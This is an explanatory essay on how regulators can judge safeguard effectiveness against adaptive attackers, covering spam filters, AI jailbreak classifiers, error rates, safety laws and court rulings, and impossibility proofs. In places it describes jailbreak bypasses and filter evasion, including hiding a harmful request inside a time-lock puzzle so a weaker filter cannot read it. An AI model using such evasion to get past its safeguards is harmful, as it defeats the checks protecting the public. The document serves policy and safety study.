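# How regulators can judge whether a safeguard works against opponents who adapt

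## Safeguards, adaptive opponents and what "working" can mean

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from misusing a system. Email providers, banks, social networks and AI companies all use safeguards, and laws increasingly require them to be "effective" or "reasonable". To apply these laws, regulators have to judge whether a particular safeguard works, often from evidence the company gathered. This is difficult mainly because opponents adapt. People who want to send spam or get dangerous help from an AI system notice when a safeguard stops them and try something else, so a year-old test may be a poor guide to what they are doing now.

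A spam filter is an everyday example of a safeguard whose opponents adapt. It scores each incoming message on features such as its sender, wording and links, and sends those with high scores to a junk folder. Spammers can open their own accounts, see which messages reach the inbox, and rewrite the ones that don't.

AI companies protect their models in a similar way, with more layers. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) learns from text that includes a lot of chemistry and biology, and some of what it can explain would help someone build a weapon. The developer first trains the model to refuse such questions. It may then add filters called classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that sort text into allowed and forbidden. One checks the user's question and another checks the model's answer. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trains its classifiers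 on artificial examples that it generates from a written set of rules. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, those rules say that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but should not help anyone make the most tightly controlled chemicals. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading companies' models, defines safeguards fairly broadly. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers measures inside the system, like the refusals and filters above, and measures that keep bad actors from getting access at all. It also includes "maintenance safeguards", which are meant to keep the others effective over time. These need their own category because a filter can stop working even if no part of it breaks.

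### Hazards that do not adapt, and opponents who do

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State offers a comparison. It twisted apart in a fairly ordinary storm in November 1940, four months after it opened. Engineers designing the replacement tested model decks in a wind tunnel and went through 76 cross-sections before they found one that would stay stable in winds of up to 53 metres per second, even if the wind struck it at an angle. Half a century later, the state planned a second bridge alongside. In *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*, Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues (2005) recalculated the wind criterion from weather records of the intervening decades and arrived at 52 metres per second for level wind.

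They still had to test the old bridge again, because a new bridge 61 metres away might disturb the airflow and the planned traffic lanes would cover vents that engineers had put in the deck in the 1940s to steady it. The bridge was changing, but the wind was much as before, and wind cannot learn where a deck is weak.

The US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* (2010) defines "adaptive risk" as threats that people cause intentionally, and notes that these people can change their behaviour in response to protective measures. Its example of non-adaptive risk is the path of a tornado. An adaptive adversary, then, is an opponent who observes a safeguard and changes method to get past it.

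An adaptive adversary who knows a measurement can change what it measures. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking skips the top two, since the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two, since they would probably fail. The attacker carries out the third, so the attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. Another attacker might pick whatever the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking come true however little the experts knew. Brown and Cox write that "natural and engineered systems do not act this way."

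Keeping the estimate secret does not fully solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's worked example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and a success against an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either target. A conventional analysis assumes the attacker will choose B and puts all the protection there. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, however, there is a 40% chance that it would not and the attacker turns to A. Defending only B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while splitting the protection saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). *Nature plays with dice*, an analysis of how to divide a limited budget among sites, reaches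 a similar result more generally. It recommends spending where the money has the most impact when the threat is chance, but spreading it to protect the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an opponent.

A filter becomes less effective as attackers adapt to it. Suppose a company finds that its filter blocks 95% of the attacks in circulation. Attackers abandon the blocked attacks and share the 5% that got through. Soon most incoming attacks are ones the filter misses, so it blocks far fewer than 95% of them, even though its code hasn't changed. The attackers don't need to see the company's report, because they learn part of the result from each blocked attempt.

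A similar gap appears between old attacks and new ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filter models. The model with the best overall score was right on 91.0% of prompts from public test collections but only 33.8% of novel ones. Young suspects that the models had already seen the public prompts in training, so some of the gap may not be due to cleverer attacks. The implication for a regulator is much the same, because the high score came from prompts that an attacker has no reason to reuse. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that a low attack rate on a fixed list shows little until an independent attacker has adapted to the defence.

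### Four meanings of "effective"

When a company calls a safeguard effective, it may mean that the safeguard blocks known attacks, that attackers need more money, time or skill to get past it, that it reduces harm in the world, or only that it is as good as others in the field. A safeguard can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

In a hypothetical case, a company puts a filter on its chatbot to stop scammers from using it to write scam letters. It tests the filter against 500 known attacks, and the filter stops 495 of them, or 99%. The company then hires a student with no special training, who needs two hours to find a new approach that works every time. The filter is excellent at blocking known attacks but does very little to make an attacker's work harder. If competitors' filters stop only 450 of the same 500 attacks and can also be bypassed within an afternoon, the company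 can truthfully say that it has the best filter on the market. And if scammers can get equally good letters from a free model elsewhere, the number of victims may not change, even after the company blocks the student's approach.

A dispute in June 2026 centered on the same ambiguity. Three days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it. Amazon researchers had reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30.

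*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's defence of its safeguards, moves between several meanings of "effective". One is blocking known attacks, and the paper reports that a new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Another is making attacks difficult. The paper states that successful jailbreaks are "very costly and high-effort to produce", but gives no figure for hours or money. A third is preventing harm. The paper argues that the reported bypass gave an attacker nothing new, because every other model Anthropic tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration code. That is a good argument about this bypass, but it does not establish how well the safeguards protect the abilities that only the stronger model has, which the government would presumably care about most.

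On how Fable 5 compared with other models, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It also reported that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The news report *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this assessment to Anthropic, so the public heard the government's view from the company under scrutiny.

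Testers can measure, at least roughly, how much effort it takes to break a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that paid people to attack successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Against an older version, participants found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight target questions, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Against a newer design they found one, which took 100 hours. A single jailbreak is weak evidence for an average, and the time also depends on who is attacking. No participant in the paid programme found an attack that worked on all eight questions against a later version, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards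 and Technology, told the agency that the goal is a state in which finding a new exploit costs more than attackers can afford.

Harm in the world is much harder to measure, because measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the safeguard. The Department of Homeland Security warns about this kind of estimate. Analysts can judge reasonably well what a flood would do without a flood wall. But when they estimate crime without locks, they tend to leave out how criminals would respond to the missing locks, and so get the estimate badly wrong.

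### Two error rates

A safeguard can fail by letting an attack through or by blocking a legitimate use. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get past the safeguard. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate uses that it blocks.

When attacks are rare, most of the requests a filter blocks can come from ordinary users, even if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a service receives 200 attacks and 100,000 legitimate requests in a day, and its filter blocks 190 of the attacks and 500 of the legitimate requests. The attack success rate is 5% (10 in 200) and the false positive rate is 0.5% (500 in 100,000), but nearly three quarters of the 690 blocked requests are legitimate.

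A filter can achieve an attack success rate of zero by blocking everything, or a false positive rate of zero by blocking nothing. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tests each defence on harmful requests as well as 250 safe ones, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe requests alone. The study also measures the trade-off between the two rates. On one of its models, the simplest defence, which reminds the model to behave responsibly, reduced attack success by 11.7 points for each percentage point of safe requests wrongly refused. The strongest defence reduced it by only 2.9 points for each percentage point.

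Anthropic's first generation of classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, and Anthropic reports that they made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. The next generation lowered refusals of harmless queries to 0.05%. For every million harmless queries, that is a drop from 3,800 refusals to 500.

Often the public can learn how many legitimate requests a safeguard blocks or how many attacks it misses, but not both. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, and retrained the classifier in August 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests are now diverted. The announcement gives no figure for the attacks that the looser classifier might now miss, and says only that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use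 research. Readers therefore can't tell whether the retraining weakened the safeguard.

Test results also depend on what the tester counts. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that its safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones and counts sessions rather than requests. Counting every attack that gets past a filter can overstate attack success, since the model may still give a useless answer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) therefore graded the answers themselves. Five of the seven safeguards left attack success at around 74%, about the same as with no defence, while a dedicated filter model reduced it to 3%. The AI grader sometimes declined to judge an answer, mostly when the attack had worked. Counting those cases as failed attacks would have made each affected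 defence look 7 to 9 percentage points better.

### How evidence ages, and what regulators see

Even careful figures go out of date because systems change, attackers learn and the stakes rise. Anthropic retrained the classifiers for Fable 5 twice in the two months after its release, and each time the earlier test results applied to a version that was no longer available. The AI Security Institute advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly because new jailbreaks can undo protection that was sufficient at launch. In September 2026, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable in cybersecurity, so the same miss can do more damage.

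Regulators receive many kinds of evidence. Mathematicians and economists offer arguments about what any safeguard could achieve. Testers attack a particular safeguard and report the results, or measure the same kind of filter year after year, as they have long done with spam and malware filters. Laboratories issue security certificates. Companies publish statistics on the content they remove. Outside bodies survey users or run covert tests in which they pose as ordinary customers. Auditors check whether a company followed its own procedures. Developers write safety cases, which use evidence to argue that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

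## What laws and courts mean by "effective" and "reasonable"

The main laws that require safeguards leave regulators and courts to decide how well a safeguard has to work, rather than setting a pass mark such as a maximum attack success rate.

| Law | What companies must do | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 35 | Take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks their platforms create | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |
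| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Assess and mitigate" the systemic risks of the most capable models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Use "highly effective" age checks for pornography and some other harmful material | Ofcom | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |
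| Australia's under-16 account rule | Take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts | eSafety, through the courts | A$109.2 million |

### The wording

The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act fall on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks their services create, such as the spread of illegal products, and then take measures tailored to those risks. Article 35 requires the measures to be reasonable, proportionate and effective. Because "effective" is a separate requirement from "reasonable", on a literal reading a platform that tried hard and failed could still be in breach. The proportionality requirement, together with a duty to consider users' fundamental rights, prevents a platform from meeting the standard with a filter that blocks nearly everything. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million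 against X in December 2025, concerned X's blue ticks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so it did not test how these requirements apply.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including by attacking them, and to "assess and mitigate" the risks, but it doesn't specify how good a safeguard must be. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (retraining a model to change its behaviour) as examples of that pressure. Because this standard covers opponents who adapt, a fixed test is poor evidence of compliance, but the Commission must still decide how much robustness is sufficient.

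The Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that margin must allow for the chance that people circumvent the safeguards. The duties took effect in August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

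California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations" against catastrophic risks. The law does not require the mitigations to be effective. The Attorney General can win a case by proving that a company broke its own framework or made a materially false statement about its risks, but not simply by proving that its safeguards are weak.

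A company with a vague framework is therefore hard to catch breaking it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. In November 2026, when California was beginning implementation, the paper still treated the level of detail in these frameworks as an open question. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

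The UK standard sounds the most demanding. Age checks must be "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, judges them on four criteria. A method must be technically accurate (it gets ages right in laboratory tests), robust (it gets them right in real use), reliable (its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence) and fair (it avoids bias against particular groups). The distinction between accuracy and robustness matters most for opponents who adapt. Ofcom expects companies to deal with workarounds that children can easily find, so a good laboratory result is not enough. Ofcom has set no minimum accuracy figure. The duties for pornography sites took full effect in July 2025, and in December 2025 Ofcom fined AVS Group, which runs adult sites, £1 million for not having highly effective checks.

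Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required platforms to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. Children who get around the rule commit no offence. AEI's *Identifying under 16s for social media management the Australian way* notes that guidance from eSafety, the online safety regulator, requires no particular method of checking age and sets no minimum accuracy. According to the Australian Government, the guidance does make platforms responsible for addressing circumvention proactively and continuing to improve their systems. Reset Tech Australia's *Reasonable Steps* argues that "reasonable steps" works "more as a defence rather than an obligation", because it does not commit a company to any particular result.

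By late 2026 no court had applied this wording to a platform. *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anika Wells, the communications minister, expected cases against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but that none had reached the Federal Court by 20 October. Two constitutional challenges to the law, one of them from Reddit, came before the High Court in November, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026).

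### Whether a broken measure was ever effective

Courts faced a version of this question more than 20 years ago, in disputes over DVDs. Film studios scrambled their discs with an encryption system called CSS, which licensed players could unscramble. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two collaborators produced DeCSS, a program that unscrambled the discs without a licence, and it spread quickly online. US copyright law bans distributing tools for getting around a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work, so the studios sued people who had posted the program.

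In *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), the defendants argued that CSS was too weak to count as effective because it used a 40-bit key, which was short even then. Judge Lewis Kaplan rejected the argument. Under the statute, a measure is effective if "in the ordinary course of its operation" a person needs information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to get access to the work. CSS imposed that requirement whenever someone put a DVD in an ordinary player. Kaplan added that the defendants' reading would give "protection where none is needed", to measures that can't be broken, and withhold it from those that can, where it was essential.

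In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court came to the opposite conclusion under EU copyright law, which treats a measure as effective if it "achieves the protection objective". The court held that CSS no longer did, because free programs for getting past it had been easy to find for years, and acquitted two people accused of helping others to circumvent it. The Helsinki Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2008.

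Kaplan asked what kind of measure CSS was, while the Finnish district court asked how well it was working in 2007. Kaplan's reading broadly won in both countries, but it would be a bad one for AI safeguards. Copyright law has to decide whether people who break a measure are liable. If "effective" meant unbroken, the first successful attack would legalise all the later ones. A law requiring companies to have safeguards has to protect the public from successful attacks, and a filter that stops only people who aren't trying to get past it does little to protect them. The district court's approach fits this purpose better because it considered how cheap and widespread the bypass had become.

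Data protection law is a closer match, since it too places a duty on the organisation that holds the system. In 2019 attackers broke into the computers of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, and personal data about millions of people appeared on the internet. One of those people sued the agency for damages over her fear that someone would misuse her data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate" security measures, and the Bulgarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the breach itself showed that the agency's measures had not been appropriate.

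The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023, in case C-340/21, that a successful attack does not by itself prove that an organisation's security was inadequate. The General Data Protection Regulation requires security appropriate to the risk, not the elimination of risk. It also lets an organisation escape liability by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the damage. An organisation could never use that defence if every successful attack proved its security inadequate. National courts must therefore assess whether the nature, content and implementation of the organisation's measures suited the risks.

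But the Court ruled against the agency on other points. Although a breach does not by itself decide the case, the organisation that held the data must prove that its security measures were appropriate. It cannot escape liability merely because criminals caused the leak, and people's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage. The Court also held that an expert's report is not always necessary, or always enough, to settle whether the security was adequate.

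### Why remaining accounts do not prove a breach

eSafety reads "reasonable steps" in much the same way. In March 2026 it reported that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts, and its survey of parents suggested that most children who had been on the largest platforms had stayed on them. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, nevertheless said that a case would need "more than simply demonstrating some children do still have accounts". As eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* records, she would have to show that a platform had not put appropriate systems and processes in place.

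This follows from the wording, since the duty is to take steps, not to reach zero underage users. It also makes practical sense, because estimating age from a face scan is less accurate close to the cut-off. Even a careful platform will let some 15-year-olds through, and if it turns away everyone who looks under 20, it will shut out many people entitled to an account. The number of children who remain also depends on how many want to be there, so a video app popular with teenagers could have good checks and still have far more underage users than a forum for retired accountants with no checks.

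Removing many accounts does not prove that a platform complies. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December 2025. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) cautions that this figure counts accounts, not children, that one child may have several accounts, and that some of the accounts may have been inactive. The regulator treats such figures as helpful but not decisive and looks mainly at how a platform's checks work.

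Its March report gives examples of what it looks for. At least one platform wrote to users who had already said they were under 16 and invited them to take an age check in case they had entered the wrong age. Some platforms let users repeat the same check more than ten times, although good practice is no more than five. Each attempt is another chance for an error. If a check wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent, 67% of 15-year-olds would get through within five attempts and 89% within ten. Attempts by the same child are not independent, so the true figures would be lower, but allowing unlimited attempts still weakens the check. At least one platform also asked for proof, such as a lawyer's letter, before acting on a parent's report that a child was underage.

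eSafety was careful to add that these practices were "illustrative of concerns" and did not yet establish a breach. Australian law looks at all of a platform's steps together, so a platform can defend one poor practice by pointing to several good ones. That is fairer than punishing single mistakes but makes cases slow to build. In March eSafety hoped to decide on enforcement by the middle of 2026, and in October it was still gathering evidence.

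The European Commission has gone further towards treating a safeguard's vulnerability as a fault in itself. In June 2025 it preliminarily found that AliExpress, the Chinese-owned online marketplace, had failed to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal products on its site. Part of the case concerned the company's conduct, as it had devoted limited resources to moderation and did not properly enforce its penalties against traders who repeatedly broke the rules. The Commission also found systemic failures in the company's proactive moderation that let malicious traders manipulate it, and so treated resisting manipulation as part of the system's purpose.

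A preliminary finding is an accusation, which the company can contest before the Commission decides whether to fine it. In the same announcement, the Commission made AliExpress's promises on other matters legally binding, including a promise to better detect illegal products that sellers advertise through hidden links. This secured changes without a ruling on what "effective" means, so other platforms learned relatively little about the standard they must meet.

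### Judging results or judging conduct

These cases leave regulators free to judge either results, such as how many children have accounts or how often attacks succeed, or conduct, such as whether a company tested its filter and fixed the faults it found. Accident law involves a similar choice between strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause, and negligence, which makes them pay only if they were careless.

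The best argument for judging results, rather than how hard a company tried, is that a platform could follow every recommendation in a regulator's guidance while children or scammers get past its safeguards with a method the guidance doesn't mention. If the law penalises the result, the company has a reason to find and block that method without waiting for new guidance. Regulators also don't need to understand the safeguard as well as its designers do, and they can often measure the result without relying on the company.

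But results depend on a lot that a company does not control, including how many people attack it and how skilled they are. Standards based on results can also reward the wrong behaviour. A platform that faced a heavy fine for every underage account could demand identity documents from all its users and reject anyone whose age was in doubt. David Brat, the US ambassador to Australia, made a related objection to the country's new online safety law in November 2026, arguing that vaguely defined harms and very large penalties "will push platforms to censor lawful speech", according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). Any results standard needs to count false positives, or it will tend to encourage them.

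For the most serious AI risks, waiting to see whether a safeguard fails is a bad idea. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, the evidence that its safeguards were inadequate comes far too late. A year without an attack is not very reassuring either, because there may have been few attempts, or successful ones that nobody has detected.

Judging conduct avoids some of these problems. Companies can know in advance what to do, and regulators can act before anyone gets hurt. Under C-340/21, a company with appropriate security also does not automatically lose because it faced an unusually capable attacker. But a standard of conduct can become a checklist. The regulator writes down good practice, companies follow it, attackers study it, and it stays on the list after it has stopped working. This risk is particularly high under SB 53, because companies write their own lists.

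Attack tests partly solve this problem because they measure results before harm occurs, under conditions the tester controls. They can help show whether a safeguard is "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", as the Code of Practice requires, or whether age checks work in real use, as Ofcom demands. Under a sensible reading of "effective", poor results in tests or in real use would probably be a reason to look closely at the company's conduct. If many attacks succeed, the company should have to explain why a competent company could not have prevented them without overburdening legitimate users. Under that reading, a company could not rely on good intentions and a long list of procedures, but not every breach would be an offence.

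### Who has to produce the evidence

Much then depends on whether the regulator or the company has the burden of proof. The company knows how its safeguard works, what its own tests found and which faults its engineers reported. If the regulator has to prove that the safeguard was inadequate, the company benefits from missing evidence. Requiring the company to prove that the safeguard was adequate gives it a reason to test properly and keep records, because missing evidence then counts against it.

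In C-340/21 the Bulgarian agency had the burden of proving that its security measures were appropriate, although the case concerned damages and not a regulator's fine. Similarly, under the AI Act, developers that do not follow the Code of Practice have to demonstrate to the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. This applies to Meta, which refused to sign the Code in July 2025. The Commission can also request documents and evaluate a model itself, so it does not have to rely entirely on what the developer chooses to submit. Signatories of the Code agree to give independent outside evaluators free access to their models, including versions with minimal safety constraints, unless an equally safe model is already available. Comparing such a version with the released one shows how much of the protection comes from the safeguards.

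Bird & Bird's commentary on "Reasonable Steps" under Part 4A of Australia's Online Safety Act advises that platforms "must be able to demonstrate" that they are taking reasonable steps. In practice, they do have to answer questions from the regulator, eSafety. But if eSafety wants a court to fine a platform, it has to prove that the platform's steps were not reasonable, and the company holds most of the evidence. Placing the burden on the regulator is a normal protection for anyone facing a large penalty, but it works badly when the regulator cannot see the records.

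Largely for this reason, the Australian government introduced a bill in June 2026 that would let eSafety compel companies to hand over board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). Under the age rule, eSafety could demand information from platforms but not documents. A company answers a regulator's questions after the event and with its lawyers' help, whereas an internal email shows what staff knew at the time.

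Under the bill, app stores and companies that provide age checks could also have to supply evidence for "validating or testing claims made by platforms", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Stronger powers and double the penalties for world-leading social media law*. Angus and Parker, in *Australia's social media ban has an enforcement problem*, give the example of a platform that hires an outside firm to check ages. eSafety could ask that firm directly whether the checks work. If the firm's records show a high error rate near the age of 16 and the platform told eSafety that its checks were accurate, the regulator has evidence about both the safeguard and the platform's honesty.

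Critics thought the powers went too far. The Institute of Public Affairs' *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban* (2026) called them a licence for "regulatory fishing expeditions", because eSafety needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a third party's material is relevant. X wanted a clearer legal trigger for using the powers. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the bill but warned that the document powers could extend to parents and children. A Senate committee backed the bill in August but urged the Commissioner to use the powers proportionately, as So (2026) reports in *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*. These privacy concerns are reasonable, but the critics did not offer another way for eSafety to check what platforms tell it.

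The new powers were in place by October. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng, 2026), citing a Bloomberg interview with Wells, reported that eSafety could now demand documents and summon current or former employees for questioning. The maximum fine had also doubled, to A$109.2 million. The government had announced A$99 million, but the law sets fines in "penalty units" whose dollar value rises over time. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions* already put the old maximum at A$54.6 million, up from the original A$49.5 million.

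On 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a much broader law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, which requires online services to reduce foreseeable harm before it happens. It covers AI chatbots as well as social media, and raises the maximum penalty to 5% of a company's global revenue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the Act also aims to let people sue platforms for harm that the platforms' design or operation causes. Private lawsuits could lead courts to interpret the new duty before the regulator brings a case. But a parent who sues will not have eSafety's investigative powers and may have to rely on what eSafety, researchers or former employees have made public.

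## What mathematical and economic arguments can settle

Outsiders often can't get a company's records, but they can answer some general questions about safeguards without them. Computer scientists have studied whether any filter could stop every attack, and when an attack is worth the money and effort it takes. The answers help separate what a law can reasonably demand of companies from what no company could do.

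### A proof that borrows from Gödel

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes that no finite set of AI safeguards can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof, which a peer-reviewed journal published in May 2026, builds on a result from mathematical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Vassilev applies Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of that result, which is stated in terms of the length of computer programs.

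The proof starts with a company policy and a checker. The policy sorts prompts into allowed and blocked. The checker is a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Prompts can be any length, and anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding a harmless sentence about the weather, so there are infinitely many blocked prompts.

The statement "no program of a million bits or fewer prints this prompt" is true of infinitely many blocked prompts, because there are only finitely many programs that short and each prints at most one prompt. If the checker could verify the statement for even one prompt, someone could write a program that searches through all the prompts and proofs until it finds a verified case, then prints that prompt. The program might take 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write the number one million, yet it would print a prompt that supposedly needs more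 than a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev infers that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this step is weaker than the rest of the argument. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of programs, not whether a prompt is dangerous, and the paper gives no separate proof that a harmful prompt must get through. The conclusion also requires that the model remain useful, since a filter that blocks everything lets no attack through.

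Real models limit the length of prompts, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev gives a second version of the proof for this case. A company could in principle check every prompt, but there are far too many. Prompts of exactly 100 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, number about 10^143, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers both kinds of error for a safeguard that decides which programs an AI agent may run. No such safeguard can block all the dangerous programs and only those, because it would have to work out what any program does, which no program can do in general. A finite blacklist always misses some dangerous programs, since there are infinitely many. A safeguard could still block them all if its owner let it block safe programs too, but the proof doesn't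 show how many.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies usually want a filter to be much faster and cheaper to run than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this gap can be a weakness. The proof requires the filter to let ordinary prompts through, so the filter can't succeed by blocking everything.

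Their argument uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In one kind, the solver squares a number repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two primes. Each squaring needs the result of the last, so extra computers don't help, but whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. With the primes 7 and 11, whose product is 77, squaring 2 ten times leaves 16. Someone who knows the primes can work out that squaring 2 just twice gives the same answer. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings.

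In theory, an attacker could hide a harmful request inside a puzzle and disguise the result as an ordinary prompt. If the model can spend ten seconds on the prompt and the filter only a tenth of a second, the model can solve the puzzle and recover the request, while the filter cannot distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The attack works only if nobody has a much faster way to solve the puzzle.

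Ball and colleagues prove that there are models no fast prompt filter can protect, but the one they construct is unusual. It looks for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions inside. They concede that this may be contrived, but point to a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. The attack is a good reason to look for such weaknesses, but it isn't evidence that any chatbot on the market has this one.

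A filter that reads the model's answers has more information to work with. Ball and colleagues show that it can still fail, even with more computing power than the model, if the harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. They accept that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. A regulator could therefore reasonably ask for stronger evidence about a filter meant to catch subtle harms than about one that looks for explicit weapon recipes. It should also ask whether the filter has access to the model's internal workings, because the proofs apply to filters without that access.

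None of these proofs shows how hard it is to find an attack. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but a bank vault is still safer than a bicycle lock. Vassilev notes that the proof doesn't show attackers how to find an attack, so companies can still make attacks harder to find. Through NIST, Vassilev recommends that they keep searching for new attacks, update their safeguards against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's work.

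### Who moves last

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game in which the defender chooses a filter and the spammer incurs a cost for altering messages. In one version, the spammer can add ordinary words to lower a message's spam score. Each word costs one unit and getting a message through is worth 20, so the spammer adds the fewest words that will work and gives up if that would take more than 20. In another version, the spammer replaces words with synonyms, also at one unit each.

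The defender also has to weigh the harm from each kind of error. In the results below, blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as letting a spam message through. The researchers used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages.

| Stage of the game | Spam missed when the spammer adds words | Spam missed when the spammer swaps synonyms |
|---|---|---|
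| Original filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 94 |
| Spammer responds to the filter | 481 | 408 |
| Filter anticipates the spammer's changes | 93 | 164 |

In the version with added words, a company could truthfully report an attack success rate of about 20% or 100%, depending on when it measured. Regulators should therefore ask whether the attacker or the defender moved last in any test they are shown. If a company fixes its filter and then tests it against the same attack, the defender has moved last and the result is a best case. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for the bypass that Amazon reported comes from this kind of test. An adaptive test gives the attackers the last move, which is closer to what happens after launch.

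Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each side knows everything relevant about the other, including how the filter scores each word. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called this assumption unrealistic and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to beat it. They found efficient ways to do this for simple filters that add up scores, so keeping such a filter secret may only delay the attacker.

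When Dalvi and colleagues simulated many rounds of the word-adding game, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. Words that helped spam get through became signs of spam once the filter had learned from the altered messages. The spammer then stopped using them, the filter stopped treating them as suspicious, and they worked again. Real spammers behave less regularly than the simulated one, but the result suggests that companies should keep testing against old attacks even after those attacks seem to have disappeared.

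### When an attack pays

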